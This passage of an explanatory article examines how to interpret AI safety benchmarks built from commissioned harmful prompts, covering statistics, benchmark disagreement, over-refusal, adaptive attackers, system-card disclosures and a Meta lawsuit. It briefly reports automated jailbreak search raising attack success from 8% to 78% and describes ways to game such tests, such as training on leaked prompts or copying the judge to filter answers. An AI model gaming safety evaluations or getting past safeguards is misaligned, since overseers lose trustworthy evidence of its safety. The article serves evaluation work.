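| 60 | 200 | 0.02 | 4.98 | 2,400 | ±0.33 |
| 60 | 200 | 0.05 | 10.95 | 1,100 | ±0.49 |

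A client with codes showing who wrote each prompt can estimate the design effect from the results. In the example, each writer's 200 prompts produce an average of 1.4 violations. If the prompts were independent, the number of violations per writer would have a variance of 200 × 0.007 × 0.993 ≈ 1.39. If the actual variance across the 60 writers is 6.9, the design effect is about 6.9 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 5.

The problem is worse when a few people write most of the prompts. The m in the formula must then be a weighted average, calculated by squaring each writer's number of prompts, adding the squares and dividing by the total number of prompts. If 10 of the 60 writers produce 960 prompts each and the other 50 produce 48 each, this average is 778. With r at 0.02, the design effect is about 16.5, and the 12,000 prompts provide about as much information as 730 independent ones.

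Vendors also differ from one another, but three vendors are too few to estimate how much. Suppose a model's violation rates on prompts from three vendors are 0.4%, 0.7% and 1.0%. The average is 0.7% and the standard deviation is 0.3 points. With only three values, the multiplier for a 95% margin is 4.303 instead of 1.96:

4.303 × 0.3 ÷ √3 ≈ 0.75 percentage points

The margin of error is larger than the rate itself, so the client can't say much about what a fourth vendor's prompts would show. Adding prompts from the same three vendors wouldn't help. The results support a claim only about new prompts from these three vendors, not about harmful prompts in general.

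The most direct test is to repeat the whole process. *SSP-Bench* generates its prompts with software, which makes this affordable. Three complete runs produced nearly the same safety ranking of the models (average Kendall's tau of about 0.93). A client who buys prompts from human writers could order a second, smaller batch from different writers at the same vendors and check whether the violation rate is similar.

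### Comparing two models

Comparing models on the same prompts can be more precise than measuring either model alone, because a hard prompt is hard for both. Suppose model A breaks the policy on 84 of 12,000 prompts (0.7%) and model B on 108 (0.9%). If each model had faced its own set of independent prompts, the margin of error on the 0.2-point difference would be 0.23 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

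Now suppose both models faced the same prompts, and 60 prompts defeated both. Another 24 defeated only A, and 48 defeated only B. The 60 shared failures cancel out, and the margin depends on the other 72:

1.96 × √(24 + 48) ÷ 12,000 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The difference of 0.2 points is now larger than its margin. The calculation still treats the prompts as independent, so the client should check whether two or three writers produced most of the 48 prompts that worked only against B.

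This precision doesn't help if the prompts favour one model. One model may have been trained on the same vendor's work, or the client may have kept only prompts that got past the safeguards of a competitor's model.

Even without such favouritism, the choice of benchmark can change how models rank. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 models under every combination of prompts and judge, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions judge because it rated nearly everything unsafe. Models at the extremes hardly moved, with Gemma 2 always among the three safest and two models that other people had modified to stop refusing always among the four least safe. In the middle, one model adapted for finance moved nine places, and two others, adapted for medicine and finance, each moved six. A buyer comparing models in the middle could get the opposite result from another reputable benchmark.

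The safety claims that prompts can support also depend on the type of harm. For each hazard category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models. They compared this with how closely a single benchmark's ranking for that category matched its rankings for other categories. If a category measures something distinct, the correlation between benchmarks should be the higher of the two.

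| Category | Correlation between benchmarks, same category | Correlation within a benchmark, other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Benchmarks produce broadly similar rankings of which models help with fraud, but not of which ones protect privacy. A claim that one model is "safer on privacy" may therefore be true only under one benchmark's definition. Three of the 13 models were modified to stop refusing, and almost any safety test would rank them near the bottom. Including them raises the correlations between benchmarks, so the high correlations at the top of the table are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also matched categories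 by name, so two "privacy" sets may contain different requests.

Averaging different kinds of tests can hide differences between models. *SSP-Bench* compared its new prompts with an older leaderboard that averages nine safety tests, and the two rankings were unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of −0.016. Two of the nine tests check whether the model's output contains harmful language, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Without them, tau rose to 0.670. Llama 3.3 70B gave a safe response to 93.8% of the older prompts but only 51.7% of the new ones. Part of that drop occurred because the selection process favoured prompts that some models failed and others passed.

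A fair comparison also needs each model's refusal rate on harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. In one benchmark, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still had a violation rate of 11.7%, while the rates for Qwen 2.5 7B were 0.8% and 0.16%.

A model can also have a low violation rate because it lacks ability. When MLCommons tested models on prompts combining pictures and text, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open systems were "safe by accident" because they misunderstood the request. Such a model could become more dangerous as its abilities improve, so reviewers should read a sample of the safe responses as well as the violations.

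### Safety in real use

To claim that a model is safe in real use, a developer needs test prompts that match real requests in wording and in the mix of harms, and a model that behaves the same way in tests as in use. Commissioned prompts rarely match real requests, because clients order equal numbers of prompts for each type of harm and deliberately include unusual harms.

In an appendix on what could make MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark unreliable, Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reflect the real world. They name three remedies: taking prompts from deployed systems, collecting them from the wider community, and recording real users under realistic laboratory conditions. MLCommons had adopted none of these for version 1.0, nor had it published a comparison of its prompts with those in a working product.

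AILuminate's overall violation rate does not estimate how often users receive harmful answers. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't show whether a product is safe, because violations differ so much in severity. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from a risk, which combines the chance of harm with its severity. They designed their categories for hazards, not for assessing the risk of actual harm.

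A developer can better support a narrower claim, such as "In a sample of 200,000 recent conversations, the new model gave a harmful answer in 0.05%," but doing so requires real or replayed traffic.

### Resistance to determined attackers

A fixed set of prompts can't show that a model resists determined attackers, because attackers adapt to its refusals. Ghosh and colleagues report results from PRISM Eval, a company whose software searches for ways around a model's safeguards. The success rate of its prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. Techniques that worked well against one system often worked less well against others. These results are preliminary and come from the company's own tool, but they suggest that testing with prompts written in advance could badly underestimate what an attacker can do.

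Persistence matters even without skill. If each attempt has an independent 0.7% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times will succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.993^100 ≈ 50%

A violation rate per prompt can make a model look much safer than it is against someone who has hours to keep trying. This is true even though real attempts aren't independent, since a model that has refused a request several times may keep refusing it.

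When a developer claims that a model resists skilled attackers, a description of the failed effort is more informative than a percentage. For example, the developer could report that ten specialists spent 400 hours trying to get instructions for a chemical weapon and none succeeded. The developer should also report what the specialists knew about the model, what tools they had, and whether they earned more for success. Even then, the claim applies only to attackers with similar skill and time, and only until someone publishes a new technique.

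### What developers disclose

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards. To judge the results, readers most need to know who wrote the prompts, how many there were, and whether the same vendors also supplied training data. Röttger and colleagues reviewed model releases and found that outsiders have historically had little information for judging such results.

Recent announcements mostly make comparative claims. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model performed comparably to Opus 4.8 overall. In single-message tests, Anthropic found a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and few refusals of benign ones. The low refusal rate shows that the model doesn't simply refuse everything. These results don't extend to long conversations, which Anthropic tests separately.

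Those separate tests change over time, which can make old and new scores incomparable. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with new threats and found the model's overall performance comparable to that of Sonnet 4.6. That comparison depends on both models having taken the updated tests.

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests, some taken from real use of its products and some from human red teaming, and reports that the newer model gave safer answers. These two sources support different claims, and a combined rate would depend on the proportion of each, so separate results are more useful.

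Readers also need to know which system was tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products released on November 9 share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. A low violation rate for Fable on requests about biological weapons would therefore describe the model together with its safeguards, and would not be evidence about Mythos. The system card covers safeguards and harmlessness in chapter 4 and the safety of agents in chapter 5, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

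Some of the most useful disclosures are statements about what a test can't show. A September 2026 addition to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The statement is about tests of whether the model itself behaves as intended, but it applies equally to tests that use harmful prompts. Even if a model answers 12,000 independent prompts without a violation, its true violation rate on such prompts could be as high as about one in 4,000, and its rate on other kinds of prompts could be anything.

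A good disclosure about commissioned prompts could be just three sentences long: "Two vendors wrote 4,000 prompts for this test. Vendor A also supplied training data, and vendor B did not. The violation rate was 0.3% on A's prompts and 0.9% on B's." This reveals no prompts and gives readers good reason to trust the 0.9% rate more than the average.

### Meta's internal tests in court

Internal test results can become public when someone sues. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor, was an expert witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over the protection of children. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that McCoy cited Meta's own tests, in which its chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time. The tested product was unreleased, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026).

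Meta tested its own product, so the result is hard to dismiss as the work of a hostile critic. It supports the claim that the product failed on many of the test prompts. It doesn't show that 67% of children's requests would have received a harmful answer, because testers usually choose requests that are likely to cause trouble.

"Up to" also means that 67% was the highest of several measured rates, which tends to overestimate the true rate. If ten categories each had a true rate of 60% and 50 prompts, the highest measured rate would typically be about 71%. An error of that size would hardly change the conclusion about a product that fails more than half the time, but similar doubts about a rate of 0.7% can change a grade. A high violation rate can therefore justify action with much less statistical care than a low one.

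The case was mainly about social media, so the verdict is not a ruling on chatbot tests. According to NYU's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026), the jury awarded $375 million in March 2026 after an undercover operation in which child abusers targeted a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that a judge later ordered measures to protect young users, costing a further $567 million. It is unclear how much the chatbot results influenced either decision.

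Using such results in court could discourage companies from testing or from recording what they find. It could also encourage them to act on failures, because a record of a serious problem looks much worse if the company released the product anyway. If a company finds a failure rate of 67% and holds the product back, its testing has worked. Clients should therefore record both the violation rate and what they did about each serious failure.

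### A disclosure checklist

Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing the full details of how a judge scored the responses. Clients should publish similar details about the prompts. Together, these facts would let a reader decide which claims a result supports:

1. The number of prompts in each hazard category, persona and language, and the number of original ideas or templates behind them.
2. The share of prompts from employees, each vendor, real users and language models, with a separate violation rate for each source.
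3. The number of writers, the largest number of prompts by one writer, and the estimated design effect.
4. Whether any vendor also supplied training data for a model in the comparison.
5. The rule for keeping or rejecting prompts, and the models used in the selection.
6. The judge's model, version, instructions and threshold, its rates of missed violations and false alarms compared with human raters, and the results from a second judge.
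7. The exact system tested, including filters and system prompt, and its refusal rate on harmless requests.
8. Any changes since the previous test, and whether the older model took the new version.

A client can produce most of this list from existing data if it asks the vendor to record writer codes from the start. The second judge and the comparison with human raters cost more, but a claim that depends on a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point is hard to support without them.

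### The case for secrecy

Developers and benchmark makers have a strong argument for keeping their prompts secret, because a model trained on leaked prompts can score well without being safe. MLCommons also hides the details of its judge, because a developer could copy the judge, use it to filter a model's answers, and get a perfect score without making the model perfectly safe.

The argument for keeping prompts secret is strongest for a shared benchmark such as AILuminate, where many developers compete for good grades. It is weaker for a developer's private tests of its own model, because the developer has the prompts and could train on them. Hiding them from the public doesn't prevent that abuse, which would matter most to readers of the developer's system card.

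Secrecy is also incomplete, because the prompts pass through the developer's computers when an evaluator tests a model through the developer's online service. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways a benchmark could become unreliable. MLCommons therefore also relies on rules. Vendors' contracts forbid them to license the same data to several parties, and developers may not tune a system to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics. A system can be permanently banned if its developer breaks the rules.

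None of the eight items on the checklist requires the release of an official prompt. Google has published the number of adversarial prompts in its child safety tests without publishing the prompts. If readers need examples, a client can release a sample it no longer uses for scoring or, as MLCommons does, publish part of a practice set. An independent auditor can read the rest under a confidentiality agreement and check for duplicates, unclear requests and prompts in the wrong category.

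Publishing some of these details could still help developers game the test. If a benchmark maker names its vendors, a developer can buy training prompts from the same companies and learn their style. The public report can call the vendors A, B and C while the auditor learns their names and checks them against the developers' purchases. Detailed instructions for the judge carry a similar risk, so a shared benchmark may have to publish only the judge's error rates and give the rest only to the auditor. That reason for withholding the instructions doesn't apply to a developer reporting on its own model, because it already knows how its judge works.
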